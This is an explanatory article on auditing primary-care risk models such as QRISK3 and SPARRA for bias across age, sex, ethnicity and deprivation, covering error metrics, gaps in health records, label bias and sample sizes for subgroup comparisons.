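# Auditing AI risk models in primary-care records for bias across age, sex and other population groups

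## Risk models in general practice and what an audit measures

A risk model in medicine is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of a stated outcome, such as a heart attack, within a stated time, such as ten years. General practices in Britain use these models to choose whom to offer preventive treatment or an early review, since no practice can assess every patient in depth. A model that performs well over the whole population can still perform badly in one part of it. A subgroup audit checks for this by measuring the model's performance separately in groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation or place. These measurements mean little unless the auditor knows how the developers built the model and how clinicians use its estimates.

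### From the record to a score

The data come from electronic health records (EHRs), which contain the coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and personal details that a practice or hospital stores during ordinary care. Researchers can access these records through the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database that collects them from participating practices covering around 7% of the UK population. CPRD can also link a patient's practice record to hospital admissions and the national register of deaths, so researchers may still find a heart attack that the GP never coded.

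*Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the steps of building a model. The researchers used CPRD to build an alternative to QRISK3, the cardiovascular score that English practices use. Their cohort was 2.9 million people aged 25 to 84 who had been registered with a practice for at least a year and had no earlier cardiovascular disease or statin prescription. They gave each person a start date and used the values on record at that date for the predictors (age, blood pressure, smoking and so on). They then followed each person until a first cardiovascular event. Follow-up ended early if the person died of something else, started a statin or left the practice, and in any case by March 2016. Fitting the model means finding the weights on the predictors that best reproduce who had an event and when.

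Everything the model uses should come from before the start date, because a clinician using the score will have no later information. QRISK3's developers departed from this rule slightly. If a patient had no cholesterol result at the start, they accepted a later one that preceded any event. Livingstone and colleagues did not accept later results. In *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2024) used a random point in each patient's history as the start date, reasoning that a real patient may need a score at any time.

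Follow-up is usually much shorter than the prediction period. The median in the Rao cohort was 2.5 years, although the model predicts ten-year risk. Standard survival methods use the time each person contributes and assume that people who drop out would have had the outcome at the same rate as those who stayed. This assumption is false for people who die of another cause, because their death prevents the predicted outcome. Statisticians call such a death a competing risk, and it is far more common at 80 than at 40.

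Finally, the developers test the model on people whose records were not used to fit it. Livingstone and colleagues held back a random third of patients, so most practices had patients in both the fitting and test sets. Rao and colleagues held back whole practices, fitting their model in 291 and testing it in 98. Splitting by practice is a harder test because patients of one practice share its coding habits and neighbourhood, and a model can learn both. The test practices still came from the same country, database and years as those used for fitting.

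### QRISK3, SPARRA and TRisk

QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). It is a regression score, meaning a weighted sum of predictors converted into a probability, with separate equations for women and men. The roughly twenty predictors include age, ethnicity, area deprivation, blood pressure, body mass index, cholesterol, smoking, family history, and conditions such as diabetes, migraine and severe mental illness. Several of the weights change with age.

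SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of people in Scotland. Most of the rest have had no contact with the health service or fall outside the groups the score covers. GPs use SPARRA, but it includes little of the information they record. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, by Liley, Bohner and colleagues, explains that Scotland does not collect primary-care data centrally, so the inputs are hospital records, long-term conditions, community prescriptions, age, sex and deprivation. Version 3 has four regressions, one each for under-16s, young users of emergency departments, people aged 16 to 75 with earlier healthcare contact, and over-75s. A patient who fits more than one group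 gets the highest of the scores. An auditor comparing age bands is therefore partly comparing different regressions. Version 4 replaces the four regressions with a combination of machine-learning models trained on records from 4.8 million people.

TRisk predicts roughly the same outcome as QRISK3 but uses a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies modern language models, to read a patient's coded history as a sequence. Rao and colleagues gave it 3,858 distinct diagnoses, 390 categories of medicine, 1,439 laboratory tests and 679 procedures, each entry recorded with the patient's age at the time. They left out free text, sex and deprivation, and did not fill in missing values. A model can still infer sex from other entries, such as a pregnancy or a prostate diagnosis. TRisk ranked patients better than QRISK3 in its developers' own validation, but it remains a research model,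 and Rao and colleagues describe what it would achieve if it were incorporated into routine care.

### How the score reaches a clinician

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes treatment guidelines for the health service. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) sets out two stages of risk assessment. A practice first estimates risk from its existing records and prioritises people at 10% or more over ten years for a full assessment. The clinician then uses QRISK3 for anyone aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, including people with type 2 diabetes, and offers atorvastatin 20 mg, a statin, to those who score 10% or more. A patient whose record holds little data can drop out at the first stage without anyone having measured anything, and an audit of only completed QRISK3 assessments would miss that patient.

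Patients whose predicted risk is 10% or higher are offered treatment or review. This threshold is a policy choice and varies by country. In 2022, Livingstone and colleagues reported thresholds of 7.5% in US guidelines and 20% in Scotland. Clinicians in England also have some discretion. NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or if the score may be too low. It also excludes some people from scoring, including those with type 1 diabetes or reduced kidney function, because it regards them as already at high risk.

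NICE has recommended QRISK3 since May 2023, and this is still its advice in late 2026. NICE's *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025) has since made the systematic search for high-risk adults a quality standard for practices. The only later change affecting the tool was a small one in October 2025, when NICE removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3 because professionals should not use that version for direct patient care, according to its *Update information* (2023). Practices should calculate the score in their own software, some of which may still run the older QRISK2, which omits several of QRISK3's predictors. An auditor working from stored scores therefore has to check which version produced them.

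SPARRA has no equivalent of the 10% rule. Scores run from 1 to 99, and NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* explains that a patient with a score of 50 has a 1 in 2 chance of emergency admission within the year. GPs with information-governance approval can look up their patients' scores and decide for themselves what to do. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, by Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, notes that GPs have at times had incentives to review patients scoring between 40 and 60, in order to find people the practice did not already know were at high risk. An audit that reports SPARRA's errors at a single threshold therefore describes how the score would perform under a hypothetical rule.

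It is not certain which version Scottish GPs now see. Version 3 has been in use since 2012. In October 2024, Durham University announced in *Harnessing the power of AI to predict emergency hospital admissions* (2024) that Public Health Scotland would start promoting version 4 to clinicians, and Thoma and colleagues expected national deployment that year. But in April 2026, the developers' project page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still listed version 4 as "soon" to replace version 3. Version 3 is the latest version whose routine use is confirmed, and the one that Thoma and colleagues mainly audited.

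### What the metrics mean

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the C-statistic. Among all pairs of patients in which follow-up shows who had the outcome first, it is the share in which that patient had the higher predicted risk. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1.

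Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and what happens. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 go on to have the outcome. A model can easily have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Halving every prediction leaves the ranking of patients and the C-statistic unchanged, but the model then predicts half as many heart attacks.Likewise, a model that gives every patient the population's average risk is well calibrated overall but has no discrimination, because it cannot separate patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

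Neither property describes what happens at the threshold, where the predicted probability determines whether a patient receives an offer. To measure that, an auditor sorts patients into four categories. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, all followed for the full ten years.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At or above the threshold** | 60 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 250 |
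| **Below the threshold** | 20 (false negatives) | 730 (true negatives) | 750 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Four error rates come out of this table, and they differ only in which total goes underneath:

- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model placed below the threshold: 20 of 80, or 25%.
- The false omission rate is the share of people below the threshold who have the outcome: 20 of 750, or 2.7%.
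- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model placed at or above the threshold: 190 of 920, or 21%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of people at or above the threshold who do not have the outcome: 190 of 250, or 76%.

The same 20 missed patients therefore give an error rate of 25% or 2.7%, and both are correct. The 25% matters to someone asking what share of heart attacks the programme fails to anticipate, and the 2.7% to a patient who has just heard that no treatment is necessary. Authors do not always use the terms in the same way. When Thoma and colleagues give the probability of a false negative within a group, they define it as the false omission rate.

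Another measure, net benefit, is the number of true positives per person minus the number of false positives per person multiplied by the odds at the risk threshold. At a 10% threshold the odds are one to nine, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

### Why age needs special care

Age is the strongest predictor of cardiovascular disease, and it also has the largest influence on SPARRA scores. Liley and colleagues estimated how much each input changes a patient's version 4 score on average. Age changed it by 1.5 percentage points, about twice as much as the next input they listed, the time since the last emergency admission.

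Much of a model's success over all adults comes from ranking 80-year-olds above 30-year-olds, which age alone could do. Within an age stratum (one age band, such as 75 to 84, analysed on its own), that advantage disappears and QRISK3's ranking falls much closer to chance. Livingstone and colleagues point out that under current thresholds, statins are in effect recommended for all older people, whatever their other risk factors. When nearly everyone in a band is above the threshold, the false negative rate is close to zero and the false positive rate is close to 100%, and neither rate is much use for judging the model's quality. Under 40 the problem reverses because hardly anyone reaches the 10% threshold, and NICE suggests a lifetime risk tool to inform the discussion instead.

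Unequal treatment by age can also be unfair, and British equality law makes age a protected characteristic. NICE reminds those who commission and provide care of their duty to have regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination. Risk models still need to include age, because a cardiovascular score without it would greatly underestimate the risk for most older patients, who would then lose treatment they need. QRISK3 stops at age 84, and from 85 the NICE guideline tells clinicians to consider people at increased risk "because of age alone". But an older patient is also more likely to die of something else first, and may gain less from a statin while running the same risk of harm. Overestimating an older patient's risk can therefore do harm, as can underestimating a younger patient's.

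### When a difference is unfair

Error rates can differ between groups even if the model predicts every person's risk correctly. Suppose half of an older group has a 30% risk and the other half 12%. With a threshold of 10%, the model flags everyone and misses no events. In a younger group of 1,000, 100 people have a 15% risk and the other 900 have a 2% risk. The model flags only the 100, who have 15 events, and misses the 18 events among the rest. Its false negative rate is therefore 0% in the older group and 55% in the younger group. Better predictions could not close this gap, because the predicted risks are already correct.

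Thoma and colleagues make the same point about SPARRA: a score can be accurate in every group and still have different consequences for each when GPs act on it. A gap between groups can also have causes besides the threshold. Some outcomes are hard to predict from a record, so any model will appear to perform badly for a group that has more of them. Liley and colleagues, for example, had little success predicting injuries, and less with admissions around childbirth. A group that sees doctors less often has less in its records for a model to use, and sometimes the developers fitted the model badly for that group.

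Only some of these errors are unfair, and an auditor cannot identify them from the metric alone. The auditor also has to consider what the patient loses by the error and whether someone could reasonably have prevented it. An unforeseeable road accident, for example, is not unfair to anyone, because nobody could reasonably have prevented it. NICE warns that risk tools may underestimate risk in several groups, including people with severe mental illness. A score that is too low for them is unfair because they miss an offer of treatment that others at the same true risk receive, and a developer or clinician who knows about the error can correct for it.

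Equal scores can also be unfair. Liley and colleagues found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived 10% of Scottish areas had emergency admission rates similar to those of 70-year-olds in the least deprived 30%. A model that gave young people the same score wherever they lived would look fair but hide the greater need of those in deprived areas from their GPs. If there is an injustice here, it is in the admission rates, and a score that reflects them accurately can help address it.

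## Gaps and errors in the records behind the model

A disease appears in a patient's record only after the patient consults, someone orders the right test, a clinician makes the diagnosis, and the practice enters a code for it. Some patients are missed at every step. If this happens more often in one group than in another, the records misrepresent that group before anyone fits a model.

Small differences at each step build up. The hypothetical figures below are for two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people who have the same disease. Each percentage is the share of people from the previous step who reached the current one.

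| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consult | 900 (90%) | 750 (75%) |
| Have the right test | 810 (90%) | 600 (80%) |
| Receive the diagnosis | 770 (95%) | 540 (90%) |
| Have a code on record | 731 (95%) | 513 (95%) |

Group B ends up with 30% fewer recorded cases, even though it is at most 15 percentage points behind at any step and there is no gap at the last step. A model fitted to these records would predict less disease in group B.

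### Who consults and who is tested

*Bridging the digital divide* (Osonuga, Osonuga and colleagues, 2025) lists familiar reasons why some patients consult less or are diagnosed late: language, low health literacy, money, distance, and appointments too short for people with complicated lives. It is a narrative review and does not quantify these effects, so an auditor cannot use it to estimate how many diagnoses a particular group is missing.

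How often people see a doctor also affects what their records contain. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These identify people who see doctors often but have little to do with stroke, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who don't see doctors often.

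An empty record is hard to interpret because it can mean either that the patient is healthy or that they haven't seen a doctor. In the cohort that Livingstone and colleagues used to build CRISK, a patient with no code for chronic kidney disease counted as not having it, even though detecting the disease takes a laboratory test.

With measurements the gap is at least visible. These are the shares of patients in the same cohort with no value on record at the start date:

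| Item | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 17.0% | 34.5% |
| Smoking status | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Ethnicity | 20.9% | 35.5% |
| Body mass index | 27.6% | 41.6% |
| Blood pressure variability (needs repeated readings) | 46.9% | 74.0% |
| Cholesterol ratio | 84.9% | 85.0% |

Men were twice as likely as women to have no blood pressure reading. Contraceptive and maternity care, which bring younger women into the practice for checks, probably explain part of this difference. Men also had more first cardiovascular events, at 6.7 per 1,000 person-years against 4.9 in women, so the records were less complete for the sex at higher risk. Fewer than one patient in ten had a recorded value for all four of body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and smoking status.

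The cholesterol figures show that practices tested men and women equally often, but this does not rule out bias, because doctors may have tested them for different reasons. If doctors tested men routinely and women only when something seemed wrong, the women with results would be a sicker selection than the men.

### Filling in the missing values

Excluding every patient with a missing value would have left Livingstone and colleagues with about 9% of their cohort. They instead used multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible ones. In their version, the software predicts one incomplete item, such as body mass index, from everything else in the record, using the patients who have a value for it. It then draws a value at random from the range around that prediction, so that the filled-in values vary as much as real ones do. The software does this for each incomplete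 item in turn and repeats the cycle until the results stabilise. The researchers produced five complete datasets this way and analysed each one.

To combine the results, they averaged the five estimates and calculated the uncertainty with a formula known as Rubin's rules:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here T is the total variance of an estimate, W is the average variance within a dataset, B is the variance of the estimate between datasets, and m is the number of datasets. With five datasets, B is multiplied by 1.2. If the filled-in values make little difference to the estimate, B is small and the confidence interval hardly widens.

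Filling in missing values this way depends on an assumption called "missing at random". The name is misleading, because the assumption allows gaps to be more common in men than women, or in the young than the old. It requires that, among patients who are alike in everything recorded, those with a missing value have the same spread of true values as those whose value was recorded. Suppose recorded blood pressure averages 135 mmHg among men of a certain age. The method will fill in values averaging about 135 for similar men without a reading. Their true average might be 128 if they stayed away because they felt well, or 142 if they tend to avoid doctors.

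The dataset cannot show which is right, and Rubin's rules do not help because they account for chance variation, not for a false assumption. An error of 7 mmHg in the imputed readings would also shift the average by 2.4 mmHg across all men but 1.2 mmHg across all women, because women are half as likely to have a missing reading. An auditor can at least test how much this matters by raising and lowering the imputed readings by a fixed amount and checking whether the difference in performance between the sexes remains.

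Livingstone and colleagues also included the outcome among the items used for imputation. This is standard practice when fitting a model, because leaving the outcome out weakens the estimated link between predictor and disease. But a GP scoring a patient today does not know whether that patient will have a heart attack. If an auditor tests a model on values imputed using the outcome, the predictors contain some information about the future, and the model appears to perform better than it will in the surgery. This matters here because cholesterol was missing for 85% of patients.

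### Counting missing ethnicity as white

Livingstone and colleagues followed QRISK3's developers in assuming that anyone without a recorded ethnicity was white, rather than imputing the missing values. Based on their counts, about 337,000 of the 891,000 men in the "white" category (38%) had no recorded ethnicity, as did 23% of the women in that category.

The number of these people who were not white is unknown. If it was 9%, as among the men whose ethnicity was recorded, about 31,000 were in the wrong category. They would make up only 3.5% of the men counted as white, too few to distort the model's estimates for white men much, but more than a third of all the non-white men in the cohort. The model's weights for Pakistani or Black Caribbean men, for example, come only from those whose practice had recorded their ethnicity, who may consult more often than the others.

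Treating patients with no recorded ethnicity as white does more harm when a practice uses the score. For example, a man may belong to a group whose risk is 1.3 times that of white men with otherwise identical records. If his true risk is 11.7% and his ethnicity is missing, the model estimates his risk at 9%, below the 10% threshold for offering a statin. If he belongs to a group at lower risk than white patients, the model overestimates his risk instead. An audit that also treats missing ethnicity as white will not find the problem, because it counts the missed statin offer as a white man's.

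Research cohorts can avoid most of these gaps by asking participants directly. In *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia score built on data from UK Biobank volunteers, ethnicity was unknown for about 0.5% of people. However, 94% of the volunteers were white, and people who volunteer for research may not resemble a practice's patients.

### What SPARRA's ethnicity data can support

SPARRA does not use ethnicity, so Thoma and colleagues had to add it from other sources for their audit. They could not find it for 11.5% of the cohort. By their figures, ethnicity was missing for about 32% of people aged 65 and over, against 5% of those aged 25 and under. The people without a recorded ethnicity had an average age of 61.8, about 20 years older than the other two groups.

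The recorded values are a bigger problem. In Thoma and colleagues' table, 66.8% of the cohort is recorded as white and 21.8%, or 933,000 people, as non-white. The 2022 census counted only 387,963 non-white people in the whole of Scotland, or 7.13%, according to ScotPHO's *Population composition*. The cohort dates from 2016, when the share was probably lower, since it was 4% in 2011 according to SCVO's *Scotland's Census 2022*. The table even shows a higher non-white share on the islands (29%) than on the mainland (21.6%). Yet Thoma and colleagues write that the cohort has a higher ratio of white to non-white people than Scotland does, although the ratio is about 3 to 1 in their table and 13 to 1 in the census.

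The appendix to Thoma and colleagues' preprint does not resolve the contradiction. Public Health Scotland searched six sources, including hospital records from 2010 and COVID-19 vaccination records from late 2021, translated each source's codes into census categories, and kept each person's most recent entry. The translation may have introduced a mistake, for instance by counting "not stated" codes as non-white. Misclassifying white minorities, such as Polish people, would not be enough to explain the contradiction, since all minority ethnic groups together made up 12.9% of the population in 2022. Administrative records also do not normally inflate the minority share. Scotland's Census' *Administrative data based ethnicity estimates 2022* used such records and reported a lower minority share than the census.

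Correcting the codes would not fix another problem, which is timing. Four of the six sources of ethnicity data began in 2020 or later, but the audit predicts admissions and deaths in the year from May 2016. The ethnicity of someone who died in 2017 could therefore come only from hospital or urgent-care records. This may explain the missing older people better than differing vaccine uptake, which Thoma and colleagues suggest. It also makes having a recorded ethnicity depend partly on whether a person went to hospital or survived, which is close to the outcomes being predicted.

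The results show signs of this. SPARRA appeared to underestimate risk in both white and non-white people, although its estimates were about right overall. That is possible only if it overestimated risk among people with no recorded ethnicity, as would be expected if hospital admission is one of the main ways ethnicity gets recorded. Thoma and colleagues caution that non-random gaps make the ethnicity results hard to interpret. The table's totals are also in doubt, so their comparison of error rates between white and non-white patients is not evidence that SPARRA is fair or unfair to any ethnic group. The fields for age, sex and deprivation had no missing values, so the results for those groups do not have this problem.

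### When the target stands in for something else

A model trained on complete and accurate records can still be biased if its developers choose the wrong thing to predict. Label bias occurs when the model's target (its "label") is a proxy for what people care about, and the proxy is less accurate for one group than for another.

The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, which studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and primary care. The study examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The scores were meant to find people with complex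 health needs, but the algorithm, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

The researchers compared the average costs and health of Black and white patients with the same score. Costs were roughly equal. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients at a given score, including worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

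The two findings are linked because $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients at the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' needs. Possible reasons for the lower spending include poverty, distance, mistrust and the behaviour of doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less effective at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A more widely quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with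 sicker Black ones until the gap closed, not from a trained model.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. This matters for tools like SPARRA, where GPs also decide what to do with a score.

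The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The 2019 results describe the original version, so they are not a reliable description of what hospitals run now.

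Later studies have mostly looked at how to detect a biased target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same kind of data. With 1,024 records, 3% of those available, AEquity could identify which of three targets (total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions) was least biased. The check needs few enough records to run before building a full model, but it only helps if the data already contain a better target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine the choice of predictors. When the target is biased, adding a predictor can improve the forecast of cost but make the model worse at identifying need.

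*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a prediction target, since it is reliable and well measured. Obermeyer and colleagues' figures support this, because an audit of the algorithm they studied against cost alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

British general-practice models predict outcomes other than cost, but some of these also depend on access to care. SPARRA, for example, predicts emergency admissions, which require both an illness and a hospital within reach. Thoma and colleagues found a lower rate of missed admissions on the Scottish islands. The score may work better there, or islanders who need a hospital bed may be less likely to get one.

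### Diagnoses that nobody made

The same weakness affects targets that look purely medical. A recorded diagnosis reflects the clinician's judgement as well as the patient's disease, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that social context and scarce resources can shape that judgement. Instruments can also be at fault, and the same review describes pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, as systematically biased between racial groups.

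If false diagnoses are rare, the relationship is simple:

recorded risk = true risk × share of cases that reach the record

In the table at the start of this section, that share was 73% in group A and 51% in group B. If everyone in both groups has a true risk of 15%, a model fitted to the records will estimate the risk at 11.0% for group A and 7.7% for group B. With a 10% threshold, only group A gets the offer.

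This model will pass an audit against the same records. Of the people in group B with a predicted risk of 7.7%, 7.7% go on to have a recorded diagnosis, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. The false negative rate leaves out everyone whose disease was never recorded. If the missed cases are a random selection within the group, the C-statistic barely changes. A model that correctly gave group B a risk of 15% would appear to overestimate it by a factor of two, and a developer who lowered its predictions to match the records would introduce the bias. The auditor sees only the recorded risk, and cannot tell from a figure of 7.7% whether the disease is common and often missed or rarer and always diagnosed.

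To find events missing from primary-care records, an auditor needs a source recorded independently of the practice, because more data of the same kind will not help. Linked hospital and death records are the easiest to get, and they let the auditor calculate the share of events in each group that the practice never coded. A higher share in one group suggests that general practice is missing more of that group's disease. Linked records work well for heart attacks that lead to admission or death, but they are much less useful for a transient ischaemic attack that passes within hours and that the patient never reports.

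An auditor can also check the model against a second outcome that measures health more directly and depends less on clinicians' decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests this way. In British records, however, the patients least likely to have a diagnosis are often the least likely to have a test, and an auditor who uses blood pressure has no reading for a third of the men. Death from any cause is recorded for nearly everyone, but it is a crude substitute for a particular disease.

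Chart review is a slower check, in which clinicians read the full notes, including letters and free text, for a random sample from each group and decide who has the disease without seeing the model's score. The sample must include patients without a diagnosis code, because some of them may have the disease, and it must be large. If reviewers find the disease in 20 of 500 uncoded patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%, which is too wide to detect a modest difference between groups. Reviewers also cannot find symptoms that patients never mentioned. To count those cases, an auditor would have to examine a sample of people whether or not they consult a doctor. An audit that uses only routine records can establish only how well a model predicts the diagnoses that doctors later recorded.

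## Choosing the groups and handling small numbers

An auditor has to decide which groups of patients to compare. An audit with one group for women and another for ethnic minorities can miss a problem that affects only Pakistani women. But if the auditor creates a separate group for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, most groups will have too few patients for reliable results.

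### Which characteristics, and where to divide them

Audits usually group patients by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place. A characteristic belongs in the audit if it could affect how well the model works, even if the model does not use it. For example, SPARRA does not use ethnicity or island residence, but both can affect what its records contain.

Age has no natural groups, so the auditor must choose cut points. The best cut points are where the model or the treatment rule changes. For QRISK3, 25 to 39 makes a sensible band because NICE's advice changes at 40. SPARRA version 3 uses a different regression for people over 75, so one band should end at 75.

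Wide age bands also make a model's performance look better than it is. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) used three bands: 18 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 and over. In the top band, ranking 90-year-olds above 61-year-olds still raises a model's score. Ten-year bands reduce this effect but contain fewer patients.

Some auditors compare only the youngest and oldest groups. Thoma and colleagues, for example, compared people aged 65 and over with those aged 25 and under. Their comparison gave a simple result but excluded 2.3 million of the 4.3 million people in their cohort. Comparing only the extremes also cannot detect a problem that is worst in middle age. Analysing every age band avoids both drawbacks but requires more comparisons and a longer report.

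Merging small ethnic groups to get adequate numbers can hide differences between them. Suppose a model identifies 76% of the heart attacks in one minority group, which has 400 of them, and 58% in another, which has 200. The rate for the merged group is 70%. If the rate among white patients is also 70%, the audit will show no difference, although the model misses 42% of heart attacks in the smaller group. QRISK3 gives different ethnic groups different weights, so there is little reason to expect its errors to be the same in all of them. An auditor can reduce this problem by merging only the groups that are too small to analyse separately and publishing the counts for each one.

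### How many outcomes a group needs

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model placed at or above the threshold, or 100% minus the false negative rate. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the sensitivity and n is the number of people in the group who had the outcome. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 50 outcomes and a sensitivity of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The interval is therefore 70% plus or minus 13 points, or 57% to 83%.

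The formula does not include the size of the group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, a study of audit methods on synthetic data, that the number of outcomes in the smaller group limits such a comparison. A group of 10,000 young adults with 50 heart attacks gives no more precise an estimate of sensitivity than a group of 500 older people with 50 heart attacks.

Comparing two groups takes more data, because both estimates are uncertain. The number of outcomes needed in each group is approximately:

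n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of detecting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. Detecting a 5-point gap at a sensitivity of 70% requires about 1,320 outcomes per group. The table applies the same formulas to smaller groups.

| Outcomes in each group | 95% interval around 70% | Smallest gap the audit would usually detect |
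|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13 points | 26 points |
| 100 | ± 9 points | 18 points |
| 200 | ± 6 points | 13 points |
| 500 | ± 4 points | 8 points |
| 1,320 | ± 2.5 points | 5 points |

Observing 1,320 cardiovascular events would take about 270,000 person-years of follow-up at the rate seen among women in the CRISK cohort. This is feasible in a national database but not in a single practice. If one group is very large, the other needs only about half as many events, around 660.

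Other metrics need different sample sizes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn against the common rules of thumb of at least 100 or 200 people with the outcome and as many without it. In their example, a model of deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, a precise estimate of the C-statistic required 149 events, and one measure of calibration required 408. These figures are for a whole validation study, so an auditor who wants equally precise results for each subgroup needs that many events in every subgroup. The size of an existing database is fixed, but the auditor can still calculate the expected width of the confidence intervals before starting, and drop or merge groups that are too small to give a useful answer.

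The formulas above usually give intervals that are too narrow, because they treat patients of the same practice as independent when they are not. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole practices rather than individual patients.

### An audit that ran short of patients

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) describes an early audit that included primary care. Researchers at Stanford examined whether two models could identify patients who would benefit from advance care planning, a conversation about their wishes for care near the end of life. One was the Epic End-of-Life Index, a commercial model that predicts death within 12 months. The other was Stanford's own, which runs only on hospital patients. The researchers checked sensitivity, calibration and the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, by age, sex, ethnicity,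 and ethnicity combined with sex.

Waiting for patients to die would have taken too long, so the researchers used clinicians' opinions as the outcome. They asked 79 primary-care clinicians whether they would be surprised if particular patients died within two years. The clinicians answered for 338 patients and said they would not be surprised if 68 of them died in that time.

The Epic model flagged 30 of the 338, and clinicians agreed with 25 of those flags. It therefore found 25 of the 68 patients, a sensitivity of 37%. Clinicians expected about four times as many deaths as the model predicted. Part of that difference must arise because clinicians were considering deaths within two years, while the model predicted deaths within one.

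The 338 patients exceeded the researchers' target of 176, but the researchers had set that target for calibration in the whole sample, not in subgroups. The model found 1 of 10 cases among patients in their sixties and 1 of 15 among those in their seventies. The audit reported both as significantly below the overall sensitivity of 37%. Its interval for the sixties, −13% to 20%, is impossible because sensitivity cannot be negative. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method suited to small numbers, is 0.3% to 45%, which includes 37%. For the seventies the exact interval is 0.2% to 32%, which excludes 37%, so the evidence of a problem is stronger there.

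In inpatient oncology, the Epic model missed all 13 cases among Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". The audit reported a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for sensitivity in this group, because it calculated the interval by resampling the same 13 cases, all of them misses. The exact interval is 0% to 25%, and its upper end is just below the overall sensitivity of 27%. Some patients were in the data more than once because of repeated admissions, so even this interval may be too narrow. The researchers found no difference by sex in any setting, but with these numbers they could have detected only a large one.

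The work took about 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, and the clinicians' answers took only nine. All ten decision-makers surveyed afterwards said subgroup performance would affect whether they used a model. The scores date from 2021 and 2022, so the results don't show how either model performs now. The reporting method is still useful because the published tables give each rate as a fraction, such as 1/10, which lets readers see how little data it is based on.

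Later audits have mostly used outcomes already in the records, which gives them far more patients. Thoma and colleagues had 4.3 million. But larger datasets encourage auditors to examine more groups, which creates another statistical problem.

### Many comparisons at once

If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist between groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. The diabetes study with three age bands used this correction. The correction makes gaps in small groups harder to detect, because it raises the number of outcomes needed to find a 5-point gap from 1,320 per group to about 2,500.

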